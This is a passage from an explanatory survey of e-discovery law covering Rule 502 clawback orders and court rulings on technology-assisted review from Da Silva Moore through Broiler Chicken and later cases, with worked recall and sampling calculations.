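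The protection depends on the wording of the order. In *BNP Paribas Mortg. Corp. v. Bank of Amer., N.A.* (2013), a New York case summarised by eDiscovery Law, the order covered only inadvertent disclosures, so the judge went back to the *Lois* factors and the producing party still had to prove that it had been careful. It kept its privilege because it had trained its contract lawyers to spot privileged documents and had used a quality-control team. Some courts also apply the reasonable-steps test unless the order expressly replaces Rule 502(b). Favro criticises this requirement in *Addressing the Shifting Landscape for Rule 502(d) Non-Waiver Orders* because the rule does not contain it. He suggests that orders set a deadline for clawback demands and distinguish disclosing a document from using it. The note says that an order does not need the other side's agreement, although a Washington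 judge refused to issue one without that agreement in July 2026.

### Whether an agreement excuses carelessness

Judges were wary of excusing careless review in advance even before Rule 502 was enacted in 2008. In *Ciba-Geigy Corp. v. Sandoz Ltd.* (1995), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey rejected a blanket non-waiver clause and required the parties to review documents for privilege before producing them. After the rule took effect, the question became what a party had to put in writing to be relieved of the duty of care.

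Felman Production, a West Virginia manufacturer, had claimed $39 million from its insurers for lost business after a furnace failure. It produced more than a million pages, about 30% of them irrelevant, including car manuals and personal photographs. The rest included an email in which a manager allegedly asked Felman's lawyers whether to have customers backdate contracts to support the claim. A technical fault had also let one volume through without proper privilege screening. Felman wanted the email and 377 other documents back.

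The parties had a written stipulation on electronic documents with a clawback clause. Felman argued that it had followed the clause and that the insurers had broken it by using the email. The magistrate judge, Mary Stanley, agreed that Felman had acted promptly once it knew of the error, but she found waiver because Felman had not tested its keywords by sampling. In July 2010 the district judge upheld her ruling in *Felman Production, Inc. v. Industrial Risk Insurers* (S.D. W. Va.), better known as *Mt. Hawley v. Felman*. He held that Felman's prompt action met the third condition of Rule 502(b) but could not make up for failing the second. Gibbons Law Alert's *Mt. Hawley and the Cost-Saving and Practical Benefits* explains that the clause dealt with returning documents, but the parties had never agreed that disclosure would not be a waiver. According to e-Discovery Team's *The Good, the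 Bad and the Ugly* (2010), Felman's law firm had also represented the losing side in *Victor Stanley*.

The result is sound on the sampling point, but the district judge's reasoning is weaker. He said he didn't need to examine how Felman had reviewed its documents because the numbers alone showed a lack of care. But the 30% figure measures irrelevant pages, so it is weak evidence about the privilege screen. His order gives the number of privileged communications as "nearly a thousand" in one place and "thousands" in another. On the lower figure, Felman released about one for every thousand pages. In *Lois*, Levi released one privileged document for every 730 pages and kept its privilege. A judge who looks at the count will treat a large production more harshly than a judge who looks at the rate.

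*Irth Solutions v. Windstream*, a 2017 contract case in Ohio, made the disagreement explicit. The parties had a clawback agreement but no court order incorporating it, and the court found that Windstream had waived its privilege. eDiscovery Law's summary lists the main issues as how the agreement interacted with Rule 502, whether the production had been "completely reckless", and how specific a clawback agreement must be.

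Those who would enforce the agreement as written argue that parties sign one to avoid paying for a full privilege review. If a judge can later ask whether the review was reasonable, each side has to pay for a full review anyway. The note's reference to predictability that lets a party plan in advance supports this view. In 2018 an Illinois federal court agreed, holding in the *Testosterone* litigation that a clawback agreement entered by the court overrode the care standard of Rule 502(b) (listed in the McGuireWoods *Attorney-Client Privilege/Work Product Case Summary Database*).

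Most clawback agreements cover "inadvertent" production, and it is hard to call a production inadvertent when the party barely looked at its documents. A lawyer who skips the review also risks losing a privilege that belongs to the client. Some judges therefore enforce the agreement unless the production was reckless. Others apply Rule 502(b) when the agreement does not say what counts as inadvertent production or reasonable care.

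The text of the rule supports enforcing a court order that plainly removes the duty of care, since under the note an order may do so. It gives much less support to a party relying on a brief private agreement, as Windstream did.

### What a clawback cannot undo

Even a well-drafted Rule 502(d) order protects only against waiver by disclosure. Presnell on Privileges' *Court Rules That Party Waived Privilege Despite a 502(d) Order* (2016) describes a 2016 New York case in which a party lost its privilege despite having such an order. The rule does not change the older principle that a party waives privilege by letting an opponent use a document without objecting, so the producing party still has to notice when a privileged document turns up as an exhibit.

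Rule 502 also covers only attorney–client privilege and work product. The note leaves other evidentiary privileges, such as the one for psychotherapists' records, to the courts' general law. The rule does not cover personal data that carries no such privilege.

A court order cannot make the recipient forget a privileged document. Grimm quoted an earlier judge's remark that a court could not force a party "to forget what has already been learned". Felman asked for its email back four days after the insurers revealed that they had it. By then the insurers had quoted it in support of a fraud counterclaim and put it on the public record by failing to seal the filing. Stanley called the disclosure "a bell which cannot be unrung". If she had ruled for Felman, she could have kept the email out of evidence, but the insurers' lawyers would still have known which contracts to ask about.

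## The first court approvals of machine review, 2012 to 2016

In *Victor Stanley* and *Felman*, the opponent already had the documents by the time judges faulted lawyers for using untested keyword lists. The first ruling on TAR came earlier in the process, before the defendant had finished training its software. Lawyers then usually called the method predictive coding, and many were waiting for a judge to approve it. In October 2011, Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck of the federal court in Manhattan wrote in a trade magazine that until a court ruled, lawyers would have to treat his article as a sign of approval. The next month, a district judge sent him a case in which the defendant wanted to use predictive coding.

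### The Da Silva Moore protocol

Five women had sued the advertising group Publicis and its American public relations subsidiary, MSL, over pay and promotion. MSL had more than three million emails to search and had hired the software company Recommind. The plaintiffs doubted how MSL planned to use predictive coding, though they did not oppose the technique itself. In January 2012 MSL proposed that its lawyers read only the 40,000 highest-ranked emails, which at $5 each would cost $200,000. Peck called this a "pig in a poke", because nobody could yet know how many important emails would rank below that cutoff. After a hearing on February 8 he accepted most of the rest of MSL's plan.

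Peck's *Opinion and Order* of February 24, 2012, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, was the first judicial opinion to approve this kind of review. The protocol annexed to it has five steps:

1. MSL's lawyers label a random sample of 2,399 emails from the whole collection. This gives a first estimate of richness and a baseline for calculating recall.
2. They build a seed set, mostly from keyword searches. MSL combined terms, such as "promotion" with a plaintiff's name, and labelled the top fifty hits for each search. It also agreed to label 4,000 emails found with the plaintiffs' own keywords.
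3. The software scores every email from 0 to 100, the lawyers label at least 500 of those it suggests, and it scores the collection again. This happens up to seven times. MSL may stop sooner if the number of emails predicted to be relevant changes by less than 5% between rounds and no new highly relevant ones turn up.
4. The lawyers label a second random sample of 2,399, this time from the emails the software has discarded.
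5. They read every email the software predicts to be relevant and produce those that are relevant and not privileged.

The plaintiffs would see every non-privileged email that MSL labelled in the first four steps, including the irrelevant ones, and could dispute the labels. They had five days to object after receiving the discard sample. If they objected, MSL could not start the final reading until the parties or the court had settled the objection. Peck wrote that this openness made it easier for him to approve the plan.

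Because of the fifth step, lawyers would read every email before it left the company. The software only excluded emails from review. Peck therefore approved a way to narrow the search, and his ruling gives little support to a party that wants to release documents unread because a program flagged nothing in them as privileged.

Peck left several matters for later. If the software returned more than 40,000 emails, MSL could ask him to limit the reading or to make the plaintiffs pay for some of it. If the scores had not settled after seven rounds, he might order more rounds, perhaps "five or 500". He also did not say how many relevant emails the discard sample could contain before the review failed.

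### Where 2,399 comes from

The parties chose the sample size to give a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence. At that level, about 95 of every 100 such samples would give an estimate within two points of the true figure. For a share *p* of the collection, the sample needed is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ 0.02²

The 1.96 is the number of standard errors for 95% confidence. Nobody knows *p* in advance, so statisticians use 0.5, which gives the largest sample: 3.8416 × 0.25 ÷ 0.0004, or 2,401 documents. A correction for the size of the collection, 2,401 ÷ (1 + 2,400 ÷ 3,000,000), reduces this to 2,399. The size of the collection hardly matters, since the same method gives 2,395 for a million documents in the protocol that Peck (2015) approved in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A. et al*.

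The two-point margin applies to richness but not to recall, which depends on the few responsive documents in the sample. At 1% richness, 2,399 emails include about 24 responsive ones. If the software had found 18 of the 24, estimated recall would be 75%, with a margin of:

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 24) = 0.17

True recall could then plausibly be between 58% and 92%, though exact methods give somewhat different limits with so few emails. To estimate recall to within five points, the lawyers would need about 288 responsive emails, which at 1% richness means labelling about 28,800.

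MSL's collection was a little richer than that. Its lawyer had told the court that about 1.5% of the emails seemed to be responsive. At that rate, the sample would contain about 36 responsive emails, and the margin of error would still be 14 points.

### The objections and Peck's answers

The plaintiffs asked the district judge, Andrew Carter, to overturn the approval. They filed *Plaintiffs' Rule 72(a) Objection to the Magistrate's February 8, 2012 Discovery Rulings* (2012) two days before Peck issued his opinion, so Peck could reply to the objection there.

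The plaintiffs' main complaint was that the protocol had no pass mark. It left open, for example, whether twenty relevant emails among the 2,399 discards would be acceptable. MSL's side had admitted at the hearing that the 5% rule for ending training early was "a number that we picked". The plaintiffs argued that without a standard set beforehand, the court was only postponing the dispute.

Peck replied that their concerns were premature. To judge what was proportionate, he needed to know how many relevant emails the process would produce, what it would cost, and whether the case would become a class action. He also cared about what the missed emails contained. The software might need retraining if it missed one "smoking gun," but missing several emails that repeated known facts might not matter.

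He was right that nobody can sensibly choose a cut-off before seeing the ranking. But the parties could have agreed on a recall target in advance, which would have stopped either side from choosing one after seeing the score. Waiting also helps only if the later test can distinguish a good review from a bad one, and the plaintiffs had good reason to doubt that this test could.

Their expert, Neale (2012), in *Declaration of Paul J. Neale in Support of Plaintiffs' Reply*, worked from about 2.5 million emails and MSL's own 1.5% estimate. That gives 37,500 responsive emails and, if the software set aside about that many, 2,462,500 discards. On those figures, a handful of emails in the discard sample makes an enormous difference:

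| Relevant emails in the discard sample | Estimated number missed | Implied recall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5,100 | 86% |
| 9 | 9,200 | 75% |
| 20 | 20,500 | 45% |

The estimate of 37,500 responsive emails is itself uncertain, because finding 36 in a sample of 2,399 is consistent with about 25,000 to 50,000 in the collection.

Neale wanted a discard sample of 16,555. He gave no derivation, but the formula yields that number for 99% confidence and a one-point margin in a collection of about 3.2 million, so it was not designed for recall either. It would still have given a much better estimate of recall. If true recall were 75%, and taking the 37,500 as exact, a sample of 2,399 would estimate recall to within about 16 points, and one of 16,555 to within about 6. At MSL's rate of $5 a document, the extra 14,156 emails would have cost roughly $71,000. That seems a reasonable price for knowing whether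 the review had worked, given that MSL wanted to cap its spending at $550,000.

In *Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Rule 72(a) Objection* (2012), Wipper, Heisler, Wittels and colleagues wrote that MSL had first agreed to the larger number and then dropped it without explanation. According to Peck's opinion, however, the plaintiffs' consultant had told him in January that the plaintiffs took no issue with MSL's confidence levels. Peck did not discuss the arithmetic of recall. He described the discard sample as a check that the software had not thrown out highly relevant emails, but a sample of 2,399 is weak at that too. If the discards held 100 such emails, the chance of drawing even one would be about 9%.

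The plaintiffs also argued that Peck had neglected his duty to judge the science. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 and the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert* require judges to keep unreliable expert testimony from juries. Grimm had suggested in *Victor Stanley* that judges apply similar standards to disputes about search methods, and Peck had quoted another judge to that effect in 2009. Yet he had approved MSL's plan without sworn expert evidence. Peck answered that Rule 702 governs what a jury may hear at trial, and that whether an email is admissible depends on the email, not on how the lawyers found it. He added that the plaintiffs had never asked him to swear in the experts.

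That is a fair reading of the rule, but it doesn't settle how a judge should decide whether a search was reasonable. Peck relied on Roitblat and colleagues and on the 2011 article by Grossman and Cormack, and neither study had tested the Recommind system. Neale found results for that system in a draft report on the 2011 TREC exercise, where one of its runs had a recall of 25.8% and an F1 of 24.7%. The company had advertised 62.3%, which was what the software could have scored under the best possible conditions, calculated afterwards. Neale also predicted that MSL would miss 65 of every 100 relevant emails, but this was weakly supported, since TREC had used other documents and requests. Still, the gap between the advertised and actual scores was a good reason to measure this review properly instead of relying on studies of different software.

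The plaintiffs' remaining objection was that Rule 26(g) required MSL's lawyers to certify the production as "complete" and "correct", and that Peck's approval protected them when they signed something they could not know to be true. Peck pointed out that those words apply to the initial disclosures each side must volunteer at the start of a case, while a response to document requests needs only a certificate of reasonable inquiry. He wrote that no lawyer, using any method, could honestly certify that a production from over three million emails was complete. This was his strongest answer, and it applies equally to keyword searches and to people reading every page.

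Carter upheld the ruling in April 2012. According to *Another Step Forward* in Corporate Counsel Business Journal, he reviewed it under the deferential standard for discovery orders and found Peck's rulings "well reasoned". Because he only had to decide whether Peck had made a clear error, his decision is weak evidence that a sample of 2,399 documents was large enough.

By then the plaintiffs were also trying to have Peck removed from the case. He had appeared on conference panels with Ralph Losey, MSL's e-discovery lawyer, and Recommind had sponsored several of the conferences. In November 2012, Carter found no bias or appearance of bias, according to eDiscovery Law's *Da Silva Moore*. ComplexDiscovery (2013) lists a May 2012 order in which Peck stopped MSL's production of electronic documents, and an appeals court's refusal to intervene in April 2013. The protocol is therefore better known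 for its design than for any result.

### Approval over an objection

Peck called his own decision relatively easy because the parties had agreed to use predictive coding, though the plaintiffs disputed that they had agreed to it without safeguards. In *Global Aerospace v. Landow Aviation*, which a Virginia state judge decided two days before Carter's ruling, the plaintiffs opposed predictive coding outright. Burns and Morton (2014) quote the arguments in *Technology-Assisted Review*. The defendants had perhaps two million documents. They said that reading them all would take 20,000 hours, cost $2 million and find only 60% of the relevant ones. They said keywords would find 20%, while predictive coding could find 75% or more for a fraction of the cost. The plaintiffs replied that they were entitled to all the responsive documents, "not just the 75%".

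The judge allowed the defendants to go ahead. His short order named no recall figure, so the 75% was the defendants' own target, and it let the plaintiffs return to court if the production seemed incomplete. The lawyers in Blair and Maron's study had also demanded 75%. The defendants' figure for keywords matches Blair and Maron's result, and their figure for manual review is close to Grossman and Cormack's. Neither figure came from the defendants' own documents. Their argument worked because the plaintiffs were comparing 75% with perfect recall, which no available method could achieve.

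### What the other side may see

In March 2015, three years after *Da Silva Moore*, Peck wrote in *Rio Tinto v. Vale* that it was now "black letter law" that courts would let a producing party use TAR if it wanted to, and he listed about a dozen decisions. Courts still had not settled how much of the process the producing party had to reveal, including whether it had to hand over the seed set.

Judges had split over whether to order a party to disclose its seed set. In a 2012 case, Judge Denise Cote gave the plaintiff the full seed set except for privileged documents. In the *Biomet* litigation over hip implants, the plaintiffs already had all the relevant documents from the seed set and wanted to know which ones they were. Judge Robert Miller (2013) found no authority to order the company to identify them. He called its refusal troubling and urged it to reconsider, but took no further action.

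Requesting parties had a practical reason to ask to see the seed documents used to train the software. If lawyers label relevant documents as irrelevant during training, the software learns the mistake and may repeat it across the collection. In *Bridgestone v. IBM*, a Tennessee case in which the judge had insisted on openness, the parties reported in January 2015 that some seed documents marked non-responsive were responsive. Producing parties answered that the rules entitle an opponent only to relevant documents, and some lawyers argued that the choice of seed documents was protected work product.

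Peck did not have to decide the issue, because Rio Tinto and Vale had agreed to share their training documents. But he suggested that the seed set mattered much less in TAR 2, which retrains throughout the review. A requesting party could protect itself in other ways, such as estimating recall at the end, looking for gaps in the production, and sampling the documents marked non-responsive. Checking the output is better than checking the seed set, because a review can be poor even when its seed set is flawless, and a sample of the output can expose a failure whatever its cause. The result depends on who labels the sample, so the requesting party still needs to see some of the sampled documents.

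The agreed protocol went further than MSL's by requiring each party to report the implied recall, the size of its discard sample and the number of responsive documents in that sample. A party that used keywords to shrink the collection before training also had to sample what the keywords removed. The protocol still set no target for recall. Rio Tinto's lawyers said the review would be complete if a final check found that the error rate among the discards was "within the margin of error". If they meant the protocol's margin of two percentage points, a program that found nothing would pass in a collection like MSL's, where only 1.5% of the emails were responsive. The recall figure would reveal that failure, so the reporting requirement was the more useful safeguard.

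### The same standard as keywords

In *Rio Tinto*, Peck stressed that courts should not hold TAR to a higher standard than keywords or manual review. If they did, parties would avoid it for fear that disputes over the method would use up the savings. He still thought so in 2021. EDRM's *A Case Where TAR Wasn't Required May Be the Best Case* (2022) reports that he partly blamed the slow adoption of TAR on opponents who demanded deep involvement and overly complex verification.

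The principle of equal treatment is sound, but a court can satisfy it by testing every method or by testing none. Grimm had already told lawyers in *Victor Stanley* to sample the documents their keyword searches did not retrieve, so equal treatment should mean testing keywords as well. In practice, few opponents asked for the recall of a keyword search, and lawyers who used keywords avoided questions that lawyers who used TAR had to answer. Later protocols addressed this by testing the whole review, whatever mix of people and software had done it.

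### England follows, and New York declines to compel

An English court first approved predictive coding in February 2016, in *Pyrrho Investments v MWB Property*, where companies were suing former directors over payments they said breached the directors' duties. Removing duplicates had cut 17.6 million documents to 3.1 million, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Predictive coding in the disclosure process*. Master Matthews, a High Court judge who handles procedural matters, approved the method for the rest. He relied partly on *Da Silva Moore* and found "no factors of any weight" against approval, as eDiscovery Law's *For the First Time, English Court Approves Use of Predictive Coding* (2016) reports. Both sides had asked for the order, so Tabatabai, in *Pyrrho*, describes it as a judicial approval and not a ruling on a dispute. An Irish court had gone further in 2015 by approving the method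 over the defendants' opposition.

That summer Peck heard the reverse dispute in *Hyles v. New York City*, an unusual case in which the requesting party wanted the software and the producing party did not. The plaintiff's lawyers thought TAR would be cheaper and more effective. According to Seyfarth's *Judge Peck Won't Force Use of TAR* (2016), the city preferred keywords, partly because of the cost. Sharing a seed set had made the first approval easier, but the city also doubted that the two sides could work together on one, given how their earlier negotiations had gone.

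In *Hyles v. City of New York et al*, Peck (2016) declined to make the city use TAR, though he said he would have liked it to. He followed a Sedona Conference principle that the party holding the documents is best placed to choose how to search them. He wrote that refusing TAR might one day be unreasonable, but "We are not there yet." Other judges had also refused to compel it, though in two of those cases the producing party had already spent more than a million dollars on another method. In 2012, a Delaware judge ordered TAR without being asked, in a case involving the Hooters restaurant chain, but later excused the plaintiffs because they had too few documents to make it worthwhile.

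Under Peck's ruling, the city might still have to search again if Hyles could show deficiencies in what it produced, as eDiscovery Law's *A Responding Party Cannot be Forced to Use Technology Assisted Review* (2016) notes. The U.S. Tax Court had given the tax authorities the same answer in 2014, when they worried that a taxpayer's predictive coding would miss documents. But unless the producing party samples the documents it holds back and reports what it finds, the opponent has to infer missing documents from gaps in the production.

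## Protocols that test the whole review, 2015 to 2021

The *Da Silva Moore* protocol required MSL's lawyers to sample the emails that the software had discarded, but it did not check the lawyers' own decisions. If a lawyer wrongly marked an email irrelevant in the final reading, MSL kept the email and no test would count it as missed.

Mistakes like this add up, because every step of a review loses some documents and the next step can only work with what is left. Grossman and Cormack (2020) calculate the effect in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*. If a keyword search finds 70% of the responsive documents, TAR picks out 70% of those, and reviewers recognise 70% of what they read, the whole review has found 34%, a figure they call end-to-end recall. If each step manages 85%, end-to-end recall is 61%, and dropping the keyword step raises it to 72%. A party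 that reports the recall of only one step makes its production look more complete than it is. In their view, this misled the court in the *Biomet* hip-implant litigation, which decided in 2013 that the software had missed only a modest number of documents. The estimate of about 60% recall covered only the keyword search.

The remedy is to wait until the review is over and then sample everything, including the documents that people rejected. Grossman did much to bring this into court orders. In July 2015 Peck (2015), in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A.*, appointed her special master, an outside expert who handles part of a case for the judge, for the parties' disputes over TAR. The e-discovery writer John Tredennick reported that she issued an order that September with revised "validation and audit protocols". According to Ahmadia and colleagues, the order was meant to determine whether each side's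 production was adequate. Both companies had documents to search, so the test applied to both.

### The Broiler Chicken protocol

Grossman again served as special master under Magistrate Judge Gilbert (2018) in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a federal case in Illinois. Her order of January 3, 2018 became a model for later cases. It required a party using TAR to name its software and vendor, describe how it would train the system, and say which documents it would exclude. The other side had a week to raise concerns and could suggest training documents, though the producing party could refuse those documents unless the special master or the court ruled otherwise.

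The test at the end applied equally to software and to people reading every page, which put into practice Peck's principle that courts should hold all methods to the same standard. It also didn't favour continuous learning, a method whose name Grossman and Cormack have trademarked.

Once a party believes that it has found substantially all the responsive documents, it draws random samples of 500 documents that the review marked responsive, 500 that reviewers marked non-responsive, and 2,000 that the software excluded and nobody read. If people reviewed every document, the party replaces the last two samples with one of 2,500 documents marked non-responsive.

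The party then mixes the 3,000 documents, and a lawyer who knows the case labels them all without knowing which group each came from or any earlier label. The order allows a lawyer who worked on the original review to do this. In their 2020 version of the protocol, Grossman and Cormack also hide the software's scores and put the documents in random or arbitrary order, because studies have found that both scores and document order sway reviewers.

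Suppose a collection holds a million documents and the samples come out as follows:

| Group | Documents | Responsive in sample | Estimated responsive documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked responsive | 30,000 | 450 of 500 (90%) | 27,000 |
| Marked non-responsive | 70,000 | 10 of 500 (2%) | 1,400 |
| Never reviewed | 900,000 | 4 of 2,000 (0.2%) | 1,800 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 30,200 |

The review found 27,000 of an estimated 30,200 responsive documents, so recall is about 89%. Testing only the software would have given 94%, because the software sent reviewers 28,400 of the 30,200. The reviewers then recognised 27,000 of those, or 95%. The estimate is rough because each responsive document in the third sample represents 450 others.

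The producing party then gives its opponent a table listing each of the 3,000 documents with its identification number, its group, the expert's responsiveness label and, if the document is responsive, the expert's privilege label. It also hands over the recall calculation and every responsive, non-privileged document in the sample that the review missed.

In the example the review missed 14 sampled documents, and the two sides would discuss their contents as well as their number. The review can probably stop if the documents repeat what the opponent already has, but if they concern a meeting that the production never mentions, 89% recall doesn't justify stopping. The order requires more review and another round of testing when a substantial number of important, non-duplicative documents remain. If the parties can't agree, the special master decides, and either side can go to the judge.

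This builds Peck's concern about the single "smoking gun" into the procedure. But a random sample of 2,000 can easily miss a small group of important documents, as the sample in *Da Silva Moore* could have. Grossman and Cormack therefore recommend a separate search of the rejected documents for important material that one would expect to exist, much as an auditor looks for particular kinds of error.

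### What the Broiler test leaves out

The *Broiler Chicken* order defines the collection as the documents that remain after keyword or other filtering, so it doesn't test the keywords. If the keywords had kept only 70% of the responsive documents, the 89% in the example would really be about 63%. The 2020 version tests the keywords by sampling 1,600 of the documents they removed.

The result also depends on how strictly the expert judges responsiveness. Documents that a review misses are often borderline, so an expert who rejects borderline documents removes a larger share of the missed documents than of the found ones. If a strict expert accepted 400, 4 and 1 of the sampled documents instead of 450, 10 and 4, estimated recall would rise from 89% to 96% with no change in the review. Blinding makes it hard to cheat deliberately but doesn't control strictness. The opponent can't easily detect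 strictness either, because it receives copies of only the missed documents that the expert calls responsive.

The order also doesn't require anyone to calculate error rates for privilege decisions. The responsive group includes documents that the party withholds as privileged, so an email wrongly withheld counts as found even though the opponent never sees it. The expert's privilege labels could reveal such errors, as well as privileged documents produced by mistake.

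Bulk email can distort the result too. *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech* (Guha, Henderson and Zambrano, 2022) describes an example from *Epic v. Apple*. Apple had produced about 3.8 million documents, of which 2.2 million were versions of one automatic notice from iTunes. Epic argued that Apple could exceed 75% recall overall while finding only 57% of the other responsive documents. The arithmetic is right if everything Apple produced was responsive. The other 1.6 million documents would be 57% of 2.8 million, so Apple would have found 3.8 million out of 5 million, or 76%. The final order excluded from the test any document that made up more than 2% of the data.

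### Rockford and the keyword search

The most direct ruling on keywords was *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc.* (2018), which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois issued seven months after the *Broiler Chicken* order. The case concerned the price of the drug Acthar. The parties had agreed to search with keywords but not on what should happen afterwards.

Mallinckrodt offered to discuss further search terms if the plaintiffs reasonably believed that some category of documents was missing. The plaintiffs would have had to notice that documents they had never seen were missing. They wanted a random sample of about 2,400 documents that no keyword had matched, enough for a two-point margin of error at 95% confidence.

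Magistrate Judge Iain Johnston ordered the sample. He reasoned that sampling discarded documents was already part of TAR, that lawyers had commonly done it with keyword searches before TAR, and that it supported the certificate of reasonable inquiry under Rule 26(g). Mallinckrodt complained of the expense but gave no evidence of it, and the case involved a lot of money. The company had to produce any responsive documents the sample turned up. If the plaintiffs then wanted more searching, Johnston would weigh proportionality again and might make them share the cost.

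He was right that a party using keywords should check what the keywords miss, as Grimm had advised ten years earlier. But the sample measured only elusion, and the order didn't require the estimate of documents found that is needed to calculate recall. The sample also didn't test the lawyers who read the matching documents, so it covered less of the review than the *Broiler Chicken* protocol did.

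### Letting the opponent look

The producing party labelled the sample in both Illinois cases, but New York City had to let its opponents see a sample. In *Winfield v. City of New York* (Parker, 2017), three Black residents challenged the city's practice of reserving half the homes in some affordable-housing lotteries for people who already lived nearby. The city began by reading every document, and when this took too long Magistrate Judge Katharine Parker told it to use TAR. The city trained the software partly on documents its reviewers had already labelled, so the plaintiffs feared that the reviewers' mistakes had passed into the software.

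They had some evidence of mistakes. The city had replaced non-responsive attachments with blank pages, but a production error left the text of five of them readable. The city admitted that two were "arguably responsive", and Parker thought the same of the other three.

The city described its training and validation to Parker in private, and she found nothing wrong with them. She also thought that five errors, plus 15 documents the city had relabelled as non-responsive, were too few among 100,000 reviewed documents to cast doubt on the process. This reasoning was weak because the plaintiffs had found the five errors through an accident that exposed only a handful of documents, so dividing by 100,000 doesn't measure how often the reviewers were wrong.

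Her remedy was better suited to the problem. She ordered the city to give the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts a random sample of non-privileged documents it had marked non-responsive, 300 in total from the files of the housing department and the mayor's office and 100 from the remaining files. She refused to make the city reveal the software's cut-off score, since the samples would let the plaintiffs check the results, and she treated the city's private description of the process as protected work product. The court in *FTC v. Uber* later relied on this ruling.

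A sample like this can expose an overly strict definition of responsiveness, which the *Broiler Chicken* test can't easily do. It has its own bias, because opposing lawyers have an incentive to call doubtful documents responsive. Recall also can't be estimated from 300 rejected documents unless someone samples the documents that the city found.

Parker also used sampling to check privilege claims. She had the city prepare a log of 80 documents it had withheld as privileged. When it had to justify those claims, it kept only 20 of them unchanged. It gave up 36 documents and relabelled 15 as non-responsive. The *Broiler Chicken* calculation would have counted this kind of error as success. The 80 documents may not represent everything the city withheld, but Parker told it to recheck the other documents it had withheld.

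Requesting parties did less well when they asked to design the test themselves. In *In re Diisocyanates*, an antitrust case in Pennsylvania, each side proposed its own way to validate the review. The special master rejected the plaintiffs' method in an August 2021 report, according to Guha and colleagues. They also describe *Livingston v. City of Chicago*, where the judge declined to impose the plaintiffs' stricter protocol and left the choice to the city. This follows the principle Peck had applied in *Hyles*, that the party holding the documents usually chooses how to search them. The *Rockford* plaintiffs got the test they wanted, but they had asked for one addition to an agreed plan, and Mallinckrodt had offered no evidence against it.

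### A production that was 17% responsive

*In re Domestic Airline Travel Antitrust Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2018), a suit against airlines, shows what can happen when a party relies on the wrong figures. United Airlines used TAR and reported recall and precision for its control set, then produced more than 3.5 million documents. According to the plaintiffs' motion, as described by the court, only about 600,000 of them, or 17%, were responsive.

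United eventually disclosed that it had misreported the control set, as the software vendor Logikcull recounts in *AI-Driven Discovery Process Produces Millions of Unresponsive Docs*. United said that recall had come out higher in the later validation sample and had lowered precision. The plaintiffs said they didn't understand this. The explanation is possible in principle, since software that accepts more doubtful documents usually finds more responsive ones along with many more irrelevant ones. It doesn't excuse the error, because the plaintiffs had planned their work around the figures they were given.

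Grossman and Cormack put the production's recall at 97%. On recall alone, it was one of the most complete productions any court had seen, missing perhaps 19,000 responsive documents. But the plaintiffs had to read about five irrelevant documents for every responsive one. At roughly $3.50 a document, the rate New York City was paying in *Winfield*, reading the 2.9 million irrelevant documents would cost about $10 million. The plaintiffs argued that United could not redo the work without training its software from the beginning, and that their own software was unlikely to remove the irrelevant documents.

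On September 13, 2018, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly extended the discovery deadlines by six months. She found that the production's recall and precision differed greatly from the control set's, as eDiscovery Daily Blog reports in *Plaintiffs Granted Discovery Extension Due to Defendant's TAR Review Glitch*.

A random sample of the finished production would have exposed the problem before the company produced any documents. Of 500 documents sampled, only about 85 would have been responsive. The *Broiler Chicken* protocol calls for this sample but uses it only to calculate recall, and it lets a party run the test after producing the documents. The 2020 version adds a precision estimate.

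### Where the customary recall levels came from

Lawyers often treat 70% or 75% recall as a pass mark, though neither figure comes from a rule. Some orders have specified a figure. Guha and colleagues list a case against LG Electronics in which the joint protocol required at least 75% recall, and litigation over the blood-pressure drug valsartan in which the stopping criteria included 80% recall.

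The 75% figure goes back at least to the lawyers in Blair and Maron's study, and the defendants in *Global Aerospace* later proposed it to a judge as a target.

The 70% figure has a better basis, but lawyers often misuse it. Grossman and Cormack treat it as roughly the best score a reviewer working without software or quality control can expect when an independent expert checks the labels, because reviewers disagree so often. They complain that requesting parties use it to demand too much and producing parties use it to excuse incomplete work.

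Their example shows how a party that lets its review team check its own work can report respectable recall for a poor review. Changing 30% of the "responsive" labels in a set to "non-responsive" and scoring the result against the original set gives 70% recall. Against an independent reviewer, recall would be at most 49%, because the original labels would have scored only about 70%.

Under the *Broiler Chicken* order, recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review only if an expert has labelled the sample blind. The order adds that lower recall may be acceptable and higher recall may not be. An order in the *Peanut Farmers* antitrust case repeated the range, and a protocol in litigation against the National Association of Realtors largely copied the validation procedure.

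The federal rules set no numerical standard because they require only a reasonable inquiry, in proportion to the case. *Technology-Assisted Review for Discovery Requests* (Lau and Lee, 2017), a guide for federal judges, discusses factors for deciding whether TAR is a reasonable inquiry. Judges have kept to this approach. In 2024, a California federal court handling passengers' sexual assault claims against Uber ordered disclosure of recall and richness but declined to require a percentage for either, according to Ahmadia and colleagues.

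A party could also easily meet a fixed number by choosing a lenient test, such as one that leaves out the keyword step or includes two million copies of the same notice. Without a fixed number, however, a party can't be sure in advance that its review will pass. Grossman and Cormack wanted an independent body to set standards and certify tools, but as of June 2020 none had done so.

They also proposed a way to avoid choosing a number. Two equally qualified teams would each label the validation sample. One team's labels would serve as the answer key, and the other team's score against it would show how well careful people do on those documents. If the actual review scored at least as high, it would be as good as a full manual review. The method requires a second set of labels for a few thousand documents, which is little extra work in a case with millions. They wrote in 2020 that nobody had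 yet used it to validate a review.

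## What a validation sample can certify: the statistics, 2013 to 2026

The *Broiler Chicken* protocol ends with an estimate of recall that can be some way off. In the worked example, the 89% estimate rested partly on four responsive documents that an expert found among 2,000 unread ones. That result is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 0.05% and 0.51%, or between 490 and 4,600 missed documents in a pile of 900,000. Recall could therefore be as low as 82% or as high as 93%, even if every other number in the table were exact. Researchers have since worked out how to put reliable limits on such estimates and how many documents a party must read before it can make a given claim.

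### Why recall is harder to estimate than elusion

Elusion is a simple proportion and usually close to zero, so a sample of a couple of thousand documents estimates it to within a fraction of a percentage point.

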